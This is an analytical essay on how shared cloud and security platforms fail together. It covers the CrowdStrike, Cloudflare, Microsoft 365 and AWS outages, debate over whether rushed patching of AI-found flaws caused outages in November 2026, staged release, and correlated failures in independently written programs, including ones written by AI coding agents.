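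Current catalogues list the flaws attackers have used but not the victims, so they can't show whether better defence at the largest firms protects everyone else. Insurers and national cyber agencies hold some of the missing information. They would need to report each year how many organisations in each size group had lost data or had to close because of a known flaw, and how many of those had a managed provider. If the numbers fell among large firms but rose among the others, that would support the displacement argument, while a fall in every group would support the providers' case.

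OpenAI's pilot could supply the clearest evidence if its organisers chose participants by lottery. Suppose 400 water systems applied, the organisers admitted 200 at random, and an outside team scanned all 400 for exposed controllers at the start and six months later. If the second scan found exposed controllers at 18 of the systems left out and 8 of those admitted, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The team would also have to look for unrecorded cellular modems, because the attackers got in through them.

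OpenAI could answer the smaller question of uptake by publishing how much of the $1 billion defenders have used, by sector and size of organisation, and how many fixes they have put in place. Its count of 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces dates from the day it announced the programme, so it does not measure what the money has achieved.

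## What the outages of 2024 to 2026 show about shared platforms

American water utilities lost control of their pumps because of attackers, but a large provider can also stop its customers' work by making one mistake that reaches all of them. CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and Microsoft each made such a mistake between July 2024 and November 2026 and published an account of it. Readers can use these accounts to check the argument about averages and disasters against real failures.

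### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's endpoint product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on every protected computer. The sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can monitor almost everything an intruder does but an error stops the whole machine. Customers could delay new versions of the sensor until others had tried them, but they could not delay the small files describing new attack methods, which CrowdStrike sent to every machine at once.

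CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of those files caused the crash. In February 2024 the company added a template for spotting attacks that abuse the channels programs use to exchange messages. The template had 21 fields, but the code that filled it in supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for five months, because every attack description accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never read it.

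At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two new descriptions, one of which did check the 21st field. The sensor had no 21st value to check, so it read memory beyond the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the file because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Many could not stay running long enough to download the correction, so someone had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. Encrypted disks also required a long recovery key. If the clinic had thirty computers and each took fifteen minutes, one technician would need seven and a half hours, and the dentists would be trying to hire the same technician. By 29 July, about 99% of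 Falcon's Windows sensors were back online.

If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of its customers' machines first and waited 78 minutes, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since begun releasing these files in stages and letting customers control when they receive them.

The best-known loss estimate came from Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud outages. It put the direct losses of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, at $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix published the estimate within a week, so the figure was modelled rather than added up from reported costs. It leaves out smaller companies and those based outside the United States.

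Delta Air Lines told investors that the outage had cut its revenue by $380 million and added $170 million in other costs, but had saved it $50 million on fuel, for a net loss of $500 million. Parametrix's model had estimated a loss of $860 million for six airlines including Delta, or about $143 million each on average. If that total was right, the other five lost an average of about $72 million each. The model may therefore have been about right for the sector but a poor guide to any one company's loss.

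Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, which disrupted 1.3 million passengers who had no contract with CrowdStrike. Southwest Airlines, which did not use Falcon, kept flying almost normally, so some of Delta's passengers could rebook.

The outage also disrupted health services. NHS England reported disruption at most GP practices in England because the system many of them use for appointments and records had failed. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) reports that internet scans of 2,232 American hospital networks found 759 that had lost at least one service. More than 200 of the lost services dealt directly with patients. CrowdStrike rejected the study because the scans could not confirm which networks ran its software, and a separate Microsoft cloud failure had begun the evening before. The study counted lost services,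 so it does not show how many patients were harmed.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and blocking attacks. One feature scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, an automated program. The scoring depends on a file listing the traits to look for. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it across its whole network.

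Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, described the failure in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed who could see certain tables in a database. The query that built the traits file relied on having access to only one set of tables. With access to two, it produced duplicate entries that pushed the file past its limit of 200 entries. The software that handled visitors' requests could not run without a valid file, so it crashed and returned error pages.

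The database change was reaching its servers gradually, so for a while each new file could be good or bad depending on which server built it, and the network failed, recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, and the company's status page, which was hosted elsewhere, happened to go down at the same time. The engineers stopped the file from being rebuilt at 14:24 and restored an old one. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, about three hours after the errors began, and everything was normal by 17:06.

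Some customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw no error pages, but their visitors all got a bot score of zero, so any site that blocked likely bots turned real people away. Access, the Cloudflare service that checks employees' logins before they reach internal systems, rejected most new logins for well over an hour. Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel either, because the login page used another Cloudflare product that had failed. Customers that wanted to send their traffic around Cloudflare might therefore have been unable to, and any that succeeded would have lost Cloudflare's protection against attacks.

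Prince's account does not give the number of customers affected or estimate the cost of the failure. Downdetector, a site where people report faults, received about 3.3 million reports, but one person can report several times and most people never do. The non-customers harmed were mainly visitors to customers' sites, including users of ChatGPT and the social network X.

### Microsoft 365, 12 to 13 November 2026

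The clinic's email is part of Microsoft 365, which also includes documents, meetings and security tools. Requests enter through gateway servers that pass them on to the right service. Microsoft's July 2026 update to these servers contained a defect. Under heavy load, many tasks waited for the same internal Windows process until the server ran out of processing power and memory. Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they focused on machines with fewer processor cores, where the waiting is less severe (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*).

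The update ran for more than three months without trouble. On 12 November, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), planned maintenance had reduced the number of working servers, Teams traffic had shifted to the email gateways and North America was at its daily peak. Microsoft described that combination as within normal limits and thought it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

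Suppose 100 gateways normally handle one unit of traffic each, and the defect stops any server that handles more than 1.4 units. Maintenance removes 14 servers, close to the share Constantin reported. Teams adds 20 units of traffic, and the North American peak adds 5.

| What happens | Traffic | Servers | Load on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and peak | 105 | 86 | 1.22 |
| Teams and peak | 125 | 100 | 1.25 |
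| Maintenance and Teams | 120 | 86 | 1.40 |
| All of them | 125 | 86 | 1.45 |

Only the last row is clearly over the limit. When the first server stops, its traffic moves to the other 85, which then carry 1.47 units each. After twenty have stopped, the rest carry 1.89 each. The spare servers cannot help because they have the same defect. Geer and colleagues warned in 2003 about this kind of redundancy without diversity.

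The real outage reached its worst point within two hours, when more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Repair was slow because traffic had built up. In the example, 17 surviving servers would face more than seven units each, so a restarted server would fail again almost at once unless engineers held most of the traffic back. Microsoft's automated recovery was not designed for such a broad failure. Its normal tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was several months old, so engineers wrote a new update to restore the earlier behaviour.

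Published figures for the length of the outage range from about 12 to 38 hours. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) gives the times in Microsoft's final report. Customers were affected for 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, but Microsoft did not declare the incident resolved until 04:15 on 14 November. The experience also varied by region and by how people connected. Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft's business software, recorded in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (2026) that he was without email for nearly 18 hours.

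The outage cut off users in more than 70 countries, yet published estimates put its cost well below CrowdStrike's. According to Actuarial Post's *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage*, CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, ran its catastrophe model on a database of insured companies and concluded that insured losses would most likely be under $100 million and at most $350 million. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) lists higher figures, including $300 million to $500 million from the ratings agency Morningstar DBRS and $700 million from the insurance broker Acrisure.

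None of these estimates covers the total loss, because insurers pay only for certain kinds of harm. The closest comparable figure for CrowdStrike is Parametrix's estimate that $540 million to $1.08 billion of the Fortune 500's losses were insured. It is plausible that Microsoft's outage cost less. CyberCube noted that most businesses do not need email to complete a sale and that staff could switch to other ways of communicating, whereas an airline whose computers have crashed has no easy alternative.

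### When the defences fail too

Microsoft's list of affected services includes Defender, Purview and Intune. Defender looks for attacks, Purview controls how sensitive data may be used and Intune manages an organisation's computers and phones. A customer that had bought the whole bundle therefore had trouble with its email and its security tools on the same day.

The damage to the tools was partial. CyberCube's analysis in Actuarial Post described degraded features, with core functions largely still working, but Kelly's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reported that many users could not reach Defender at all. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), citing the final report, said that a feature that removes malicious emails after delivery ran late because it could not get fresh threat information. Safe Links, which checks web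 addresses when users click them, also had problems, and some users may have seen an option to skip the check.

While the clinic uses CrowdStrike as its endpoint product, a Microsoft outage leaves its computers protected and visible to its monitoring firm. If it moved to Defender, the same outage could delay staff email, weaken link checks and hide some alerts from the monitoring firm. CyberCube knew of no data leak during the November outage, but an attacker who struck during the next one would face weaker defences.

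The November outage was not the first. TechRadar's *Major Microsoft 365 outage left users without access to emails and files* reports a January 2026 outage that affected Defender and Purview as well as Outlook. Microsoft fixed it about 12 hours later and attributed it to servers in North America that were not processing traffic as expected.

SentinelOne, a rival to CrowdStrike, had a different kind of failure on 29 May 2025. An old control system misread the company's network settings and overwrote them, removing the routes that connected its services. For about seven hours, customers could not open the console that shows alerts, though SentinelOne reported that its software kept protecting their computers. That protection might have been enough for a clinic with no security staff, but a monitoring firm that relied on the console would have been unable to see alerts.

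Defender for Cloud Apps, a Microsoft product that looks for suspicious activity in online services, failed without locking anyone out. From 17 February 2025, a coding error stopped some login records from reaching it, and Microsoft did not fix the error until 30 November. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) listed activity alerts, anomaly detection and investigation tools among the functions affected. The records were still available elsewhere in Microsoft's systems, but an analyst who trusted the product would have seen fewer logins and had no reason to look for the rest. Outage statistics would not count this as downtime, although it could be worse for security than a console that doesn't open, which analysts would notice.

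### The chlorine alarm

The most serious injury that press reports connect to the Microsoft outage happened at the Hotel Ling Bao, part of the Phantasialand theme park in Brühl, near Cologne. On 13 November an automatic dosing system put too much chlorine into the pool. Fifteen guests needed assessment and four went to hospital, according to the local fire department (EconoTimes, *German Hotel Operator Says Chlorine Alert Failed Amid Microsoft Outage; 15 Hurt*, 2026). One had a moderate injury and stayed under observation.

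The evidence for the link to Microsoft is weaker. The hotel's operator told the German broadcaster WDR that an email warning had not arrived because of the outage. The timing fits, since the outage lasted until 17:10 German time that Friday. Microsoft found no business emails that were permanently lost, so the warning may have arrived too late to be useful. But the operator has an interest in pointing to an outside cause, and there is no public technical report on the alarm.

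No Microsoft service controlled the dosing system, according to *Microsoft's Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned* (Wilkins, 2026), so the article goes too far in describing the injuries as a direct result of the outage. If the operator is right, the outage removed a chance to close the pool in time. The hotel also seems to have relied heavily on email for an urgent warning, when a siren or text message would have reached its staff by another route.

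The guests had not chosen Microsoft or the alarm. Loss estimates based on business interruption insurance barely include harm like theirs, which is one reason a small insured loss doesn't prove that an outage did little harm.

### Failures at the cloud layer

AWS had a long outage on 19 and 20 October 2025. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traced the outage to the software that updates the internet addresses of a widely used database. Two copies were working at once. One was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one, and the other then deleted the old set as obsolete. That left the database with no address, so programs could not find it.

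AWS restored the address in under three hours, but the system that starts new rented computers had depended on the same database. When the database returned, that system had too many overdue tasks to clear, and full recovery took more than 14 hours. CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* put the potential losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars. CyberCube estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million, and one of CRN's headlines used the top figure. That range is too wide to show whether the AWS outage cost more than Microsoft's.

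A week after the AWS failure, an outage at Azure, Microsoft's cloud, hit an airline, an airport and a large telecommunications company, CRN reported. An executive at ABM Technology Group, a managed service provider in North Dakota, told CRN that the outage had affected Azure and Microsoft 365 products that his own firm used. When customers call such a firm for help during an outage, it may have lost its own tools too.

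The failures in the Gulf in March 2026 came from physical damage, not software. AWS reported that drones had hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. Cloud companies normally split each region into several separate sites so that customers can survive losing one to a fire or a power cut, but a war can damage several sites in the same region. AWS advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world. A bank that had spread its systems across two sites in the Emirates was still exposed, but one with a copy in Europe could have carried on if the law allowed it to keep its data there.

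### Better on average, worse at worst

The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, compared outages at AWS, Azure and Google Cloud and found that availability improved in 2025 but the worst cases got worse (*Cloud availability improved in 2025 — but worst cases worsen*, July 2026). All three companies still had occasional failures at single sites or regions, which customers could survive by running their systems in more than one place. But Google and Microsoft also had failures across many regions at once, which probably stopped even customers that had planned to switch to another region.

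Both parts of that finding can be true. Suppose a cloud company has ten regions with 1,000 customers each. In the first year, every region goes down for ten hours, all at different times. In the second year, each region goes down separately for four hours, and a fault in a shared control system stops all ten for another four.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Hours lost by a customer in one region | 10 | 8 |
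| Hours lost by a customer that can switch regions | 0 | 4 |
| Most customers down at once | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The typical customer is better off in the second year, but the careful customer that paid for a second region is worse off, and so is anyone who depends on many customers working at the same time. An average over all customers would show only the improvement.

Average availability does not always improve either. *Microsoft 365 Quarterly Uptime Number Sinks to New Low* reported that Microsoft 365 was available 99.526% of the time in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest figure on record. That is about ten hours of lost service over 90 days, compared with roughly two hours at 99.9%. The uptime figure is an average across all products and commercial regions, so some customers lost much more time and others none.

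Over a longer period, outages have become less common among data centre operators, including organisations that run their own. In Uptime's *Annual Outage Analysis 2025*, 53% of operators had suffered an outage in the previous three years, down from 78% in 2020. This slightly weakens the case for sharing, because the independent systems that a shared platform replaces have become more reliable too. But people who run data centres are not typical of small organisations. A clinic deciding whether to replace the mail server in its cupboard with Microsoft 365 would probably not be in the survey.

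CrowdStrike's record allows a rough test of the providers' strongest argument, that preventing many ordinary losses outweighs one large failure. Parametrix's estimate of the losses from the crash averages about $44 million for each affected Fortune 500 company. Falcon has been on sale for about 13 years and has had one failure on that scale, so the average cost to such a company was about $3.4 million a year. The casino company MGM Resorts put the cost of a single cyber attack in 2023 at about $100 million. If Falcon prevented one attack of that size at each affected company every 29 years, the savings would cover the cost of the outage.

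That is an encouraging result, but it depends on one event. If failures like this happen at random, one in 13 years is consistent with a true rate between about once in two years and once in 500 years. The yearly cost to the company could be anywhere from less than $100,000 to $19 million. A rival product might also have prevented the same attacks without the crash. The outage is therefore no good reason to think that CrowdStrike's customers would have been safer without endpoint protection, and it is little help in judging whether another product would have been safer.

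The evidence on tail loss is stronger because it depends less on how often failures happen. The outages suggest what raises b, the number in the earlier example of 1,000 organisations for how much worse each loss becomes when others fail too.

| | CrowdStrike | Cloudflare | Microsoft 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from the change to the harm | 5 months | Under half an hour | Over 3 months |
| Length of the disruption | Up to 10 days | 3 hours, or 6 for full recovery | Just under 24 hours |
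| How engineers repaired it | Often by hand, one computer at a time | Centrally | Centrally, with a new update |
| What customers could use instead | Often nothing | Another site, in some cases | Phones and other messaging |

CrowdStrike's failure seems to have had the highest b. Its customers needed the same technicians at the same time, and their own customers often had no alternative. Cloudflare could restore service for all its customers at once, so its b was probably low.

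Microsoft's outage falls between them, and it shows that a backlog can slow central repair. Each restarted server had to handle the waiting traffic of millions of users. Google had a similar problem in June 2025, when its restarted systems overloaded a database they all depended on, and so did AWS that October. A small provider would have a smaller backlog but probably fewer engineers to clear it.

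A provider's number of customers is a poor guide to how much damage its failure would cause. Microsoft 365 has far more users than Falcon has protected computers, but its outage probably cost less because people could work around it. At the same market share, a provider whose failure stops computers from starting or blocks every login is more dangerous than one whose failure delays messages.

The physiotherapists next door to the clinic had no Falcon sensor, so their computers kept working on 19 July 2024. This did not protect their patients, however, if the GP practices that refer them could not open the patients' records.

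Shared platforms therefore do produce large joint failures, as critics say, though most customers may still lose less in an ordinary year, as the providers argue. Better design could reduce this trade-off. None of the three companies tested its change on a small group under realistic conditions before everyone depended on it. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare each sent a bad file everywhere within minutes. Microsoft's update had been in ordinary use for months, and a staged release would have caught the defect only if the test group had included newer servers under a load as heavy as that of 12 November.

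## Whether the rush to fix flaws found by AI causes outages

The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare failures both involved files for security products, which the companies sent out quickly because a defence is most useful before an attack. AI models now find flaws much faster than people did, so there are many more urgent changes to make. In November 2026, Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple, United Airlines and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages within about a week. Some American officials and bankers blamed hurried fixes, but the operators' own explanations fit that theory in only a few cases.

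### How more fixes could mean more outages

Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Stanciuc's *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (2026). That month, Bank of America had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos and other frontier models had found, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of America Deploys 4,000 Workers to Patch Vulnerabilities* (2026).

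Every fix changes working software, so it might break something. Suppose each fix has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an outage at a bank that installs them all. At 170 fixes a month, the bank has a 1.7% chance of an outage each month. At 1,400, the chance is 13%. If testers also have only an eighth of the time for each fix, and this doubles the chance that they miss a fault, the monthly risk rises to 24%. These odds are invented, but they illustrate how more fixes can raise the risk even if each is as safe as before, and how rushed testing can raise it further.

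Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American nonprofit, said in *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) that staff were under pressure to apply large numbers of fixes and "don't always have time to fully test every update". He expected the number of flaws to peak and then fall as companies repaired the underlying problems, which would make the extra outages temporary.

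The resulting outages could coincide for different reasons. If a provider's patch is faulty, everyone who installs it can fail together, as CrowdStrike's customers did. Organisations can also fail in the same week because newly found flaws put them all under pressure to patch quickly and each makes its own mistake. Buying from different vendors would not prevent that if the models were finding flaws in all the vendors' products.

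### Patching at once or waiting a week

Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance that a patch is faulty and closes the clinic for a day, costing £10,000. Installing it at once then has an expected cost of £20. If the clinic waits a week, other users will probably have found nine out of ten such faults, which cuts the expected cost to £2. But waiting gives attackers a week to exploit the flaw the patch fixes, and a break-in costs £500,000.

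| Chance of a break-in during the week | Install at once | Wait a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | £20 | £7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £20 | £52 |
| 1 in 1,000 | £20 | £502 |

The clinic should wait to patch only if the chance of a break-in is below about 1 in 28,000. For most flaws the chance is probably lower than that, since attackers never use the great majority of them, but a mistake about a dangerous flaw does far more harm than a mistake about a harmless one. A clinic that can't tell the two apart should patch quickly.

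Poorly tested patches can make waiting the better choice. If the chance of a fault rose to 1 in 100, installing at once would cost £100 on average, while waiting would cost £60 in the middle row. A series of bad patches could therefore persuade sensible customers to leave flaws open for longer. Waiting also works only if others install first. If every clinic waits a week, nobody finds the fault until the week is over.

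### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

The clearest documented example of an urgent security change causing an outage is a Cloudflare failure four months before Project Glasswing. The outage began at about 08:47 UTC and lasted about 25 minutes. Cloudflare ruled out an attack and attributed the failure to configuration changes meant to shield its customers from a serious flaw that had just become public in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building web pages.

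Cloudflare's engineers were rolling out an urgent protective change in stages, increasing how much of each web request its firewall could inspect. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they switched it off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. Switching off the tool looked harmless, but it triggered an old fault in one version of Cloudflare's software, which hit customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic.

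Cloudflare's 25 minutes of error pages are good evidence that urgency can cause an outage, but they don't show that the company was wrong to hurry. The outage may well have harmed its customers less than a few successful break-ins would have.

### The outages of November 2026

To blame the rush to patch for an outage, investigators would need to show that a security fix triggered it and that the fix was tested less than usual because of the rush. To blame AI, they would also need to show that a model had found the flaw or that fear of attackers' models had caused the rush. The operators' explanations come mostly from Deutscher's *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (2026) and ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

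| Organisation | What failed | Operator's explanation | Evidence of a rushed security fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email and other services for nearly a day | An old defect that appeared under heavy load | Weak |
| FAA | Air traffic network for over four hours | A router installation that flooded the network | None |
| JPMorgan Chase | Online banking | A "software bug" | Claims by other people |
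| Apple | iCloud and Apple Pay | An "internal update" | None either way |
| United Airlines | Pilots' apps for 30 minutes | A technical issue | None either way |
| NSA | Internal classified network | Scheduled maintenance | A senior official's statement |

None of them blamed attackers. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) did not either, and the bureau's deputy director told a House committee that FBI agents had found no malicious activity.

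The FAA's failure is the best explained, and it does not fit the theory that rushed patching is to blame. On 13 November a contractor, L3Harris, was installing new equipment at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a long programme to replace old routers and copper lines. The site began sending about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, flooding the network that L3Harris runs for the FAA. Instability spread to 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). The FAA stopped departures nationwide, disrupting more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers (CNA, *L3Harris blames router 'incompatibility' in US ground stop*, 2026).

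The companies and officials still disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new device, told Burke (2026, *L3Harris Technologies*) that it had worked exactly as L3Harris configured it. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford called it a bad installation and configuration that exposed a design flaw. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy added that L3Harris had not monitored the network adequately during the work (Airways, *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*). But all of them describe an equipment upgrade, and none mentions a security patch.

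Microsoft's case is also a poor example of a rushed fix causing an outage, because the main defect had been in its software since July. Deutscher reported that Microsoft's early explanation mentioned a second bug, which appeared the day before the outage. A hurried fix could have introduced that bug, but Microsoft did not say so. More patching might also mean more of the planned maintenance that left Microsoft short of servers, but this is a guess.

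The evidence is stronger for the banks. Three anonymous sources told the Washington Sun, a news outlet, that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately blamed the outages on patches for flaws found by AI, which had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team also linked botched patches to the bank and NSA outages. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, then said publicly that real-time AI security patching was behind the recent glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). His bank had an outage that week too, so he should know what happened there, though not necessarily at JPMorgan. He also had a reason to prefer this explanation, because an outage caused by strengthening the bank's defences sounds better than one caused by carelessness.

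The claim that patching caused an outage at the NSA comes mainly from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American spy agencies. Clayton said that patches for a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, had caused outages, including at the NSA (Price and Claman, 2026, *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages*). The NSA described a temporary decline in performance during scheduled maintenance and did not name PHP as the cause, according to *Clayton Says U.S. Outages Show No Signs of a Coordinated Cyberattack* (EconoTimes, 2026). Both accounts could be right, because installing patches is a normal part of maintenance. Neither shows that anyone skipped tests or that an AI model found the PHP flaw.

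Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) fact-checked the Washington Sun's report and rated its central claim misleading because the official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted it. That reasoning is fair for the FAA but goes too far for JPMorgan and the NSA. A patch can contain a software bug, so JPMorgan's two-word explanation does not rule out a patch as the cause.

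Clayton also made a broader claim, telling the House committee that the outages were separate and came from "maintenance and technical changes", which would include the FAA's router and Apple's update. But organisations make such changes all the time, with or without AI. The administration's earlier explanations did not help its credibility on the subject. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) notes that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had suggested on television that AI might be responsible for the ground stop. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything".

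The rush to patch may therefore explain the NSA's outage and some of the banks' trouble. It does not explain the FAA's outage and probably not Microsoft's, which did the most visible damage.

### Releasing a fix in stages

A provider can reduce the risk by sending a fix to a few customers first and pausing before sending it to the rest. Suppose it serves 1,000 clinics, with the same costs as before, and ten of them get the fix first. A day's pause reveals 90% of faults, and an hour's pause reveals 50%. The table gives the total expected cost across all 1,000 clinics for two levels of danger from attackers.

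| Release plan | Break-in chance of 1 in 10,000 a week | Break-in chance of 1 in 1,000 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Ten clinics, then a day's pause | £9,250 | £73,000 |
| Ten clinics, then an hour's pause | £10,400 | £13,000 |

For the less dangerous flaw, a day's pause is slightly better than an hour's. For the more dangerous one, a day's pause is much worse than no pause, but an hour's pause still saves money compared with none. Urgency therefore justifies shortening the stages but rarely justifies skipping them. The calculation also omits the repair queue that forms when 1,000 clinics fail together. Including it would strengthen the case against releasing to everyone at once.

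Releasing a fix in stages has drawbacks besides delay. If ten of 1,000 clinics get it first, they take a risk for the other 990, so a provider might test it on its own staff's computers first or offer a discount to clinics that volunteer to go first. Attackers can also study the fix as soon as the first group has it, before most customers do.

The fault may also not appear in the first group. The FAA had installed 68 similar devices without problems before the one at El Dorado, where Bedford said three elements combined at exactly the same time. A gradual release finds faults that occur on ordinary machines, as CrowdStrike's did. Faults caused by rare combinations are harder to catch, and the main protection against them is to stop a failure from spreading. The FAA's network stabilised after L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Texas.

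Rollback, or restoring the previous version, limits the damage when testing misses a fault. The provider has to keep the old version ready and check that it can be restored, which takes engineers' time on every release. Rolling back a security fix reopens the flaw, so the provider needs a temporary defence, such as blocking suspicious traffic. Rollback must also work on a system that is already broken, and CrowdStrike and Microsoft both struggled with this.

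Cloudflare has since finished a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which included new tools for safer configuration changes. A cheaper measure would be to warn customers before a large update. Mullin proposed discussing this with companies but not requiring it. With a day's notice, the clinic could print its appointment list.

### Counting the fixes that fail

Six outages in a week are not enough to tell whether patching has become more dangerous, because nobody has published how many fixes these organisations installed or how many outages they would have had anyway. Mosk found that firms with access to Mythos Preview did not become slower at fixing flaws, but fast fixes can still be faulty.

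The missing figure is the number of outages per fix. Suppose large banks installed 10,000 fixes in the last quarter of 2025 and 20 of them caused outages. If they installed 80,000 a year later and 160 caused outages, each fix was as safe as before and only the number of fixes had grown. The banks should then be choosier about which flaws they fix urgently. If 320 caused outages instead, each fix had become twice as risky, which would suggest poor testing and justify hiring more testers or adding stages.

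Operators would need to report whether a security fix triggered each outage, whether an AI model found the flaw, and how long the fix had been available and under test. Software companies could publish a simpler number now, the share of each month's fixes that they later had to withdraw or correct. Banks would also have to count the attacks that their patched systems blocked, because outage figures alone would leave out the benefits of patching.

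## Whether a second provider gives independent protection

Careful patching makes a provider less likely to fail, but a customer can also prepare for failure by paying a second provider to take over. This helps only if the second provider still works when the first fails, and separate companies can fail for the same reason.

### The chance of losing both

Let p be the chance that a provider fails in a given year, the same for both providers. Let r be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The chance that both fail is:

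p² + rp(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that both providers fail if their failures are independent. The second is the covariance of their failures, the extra chance due to their tendency to fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a general form in which the two failure rates can differ, and follows a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985.

In the earlier example of 1,000 organisations, the shared provider failed in 0.5% of years. If r is 0.1, two such providers both fail in about 0.052% of years, which is a tenth of the single-provider figure but about twenty times the 0.0025% that independence would give. Even 0.0025% overstates the risk to a customer that needs only one provider at a time, because two unrelated failures in the same year would usually come in different weeks. Nearly all the risk of losing both providers at once therefore comes from shared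 causes.

The correlation (r) between two providers' failures is about 0.1 if a tenth of each provider's failures have a shared cause. Suppose each provider's own faults stop it in 0.45% of years, and both run on a cloud host that fails in 0.05% of years. Each provider then fails in about 0.5% of years, and both fail in about 0.052% of years, nearly always because of the host.

| Correlation r | Both providers fail | At least one fails |
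|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025% | 0.998% |
| 0.1 | 0.052% | 0.948% |
| 0.5 | 0.251% | 0.749% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The last column applies when either failure stops work. If the clinic runs two endpoint products on each computer, a fault in either can crash Windows, as Falcon's did, so the second product raises the risk of a crash from 0.5% to 0.95% a year. Likewise, if the clinic keeps a spare copy of its records with a second cloud company, a break-in at either company exposes patients' records.

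A second product may still be worthwhile despite the extra crashes. If a crash cost the clinic £100,000, the extra crashes would add about £450 a year to its expected loss. Break-ins cost the clinic £10,000 a year on average, so a second product that stopped one in ten would save £1,000 a year. The licence fee, the extra alerts and the chance that the two products interfere with each other are likely to matter more than the crashes.

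### Programs written separately

Large failures at security companies are too rare to give a useful estimate of r. Programs are easier to study, because a researcher can run many of them on the same million inputs and see which ones fail together.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer follows the majority's answer. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students did not communicate, and each program had to pass 200 tests before the main trial. The programs still failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later work by the same team traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, chiefly in geometry.

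Eckhardt and Lee's model shows how programs can fail on the same inputs without any copying. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of the hard ones and on none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs, but two programs both fail on a quarter of the hard ones, or 0.25% of all inputs. That is 100 times the rate if failures were independent, and it makes r about 0.5.

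*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI tools in place of students. It combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 set-ups, each of which wrote one program. The 48 programs that passed the 200 tests were then run on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

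The results for individual pairs are more informative than the total. Only 21 programs failed at all, and they form 158 pairs in which the two programs came from different tools. In 87 of these pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, so r was 1 and the second program gave no protection. In another 50, r was zero or below. Changing the programming language did not remove the problem, since 81 of 146 pairs written in different languages also failed on identical inputs.

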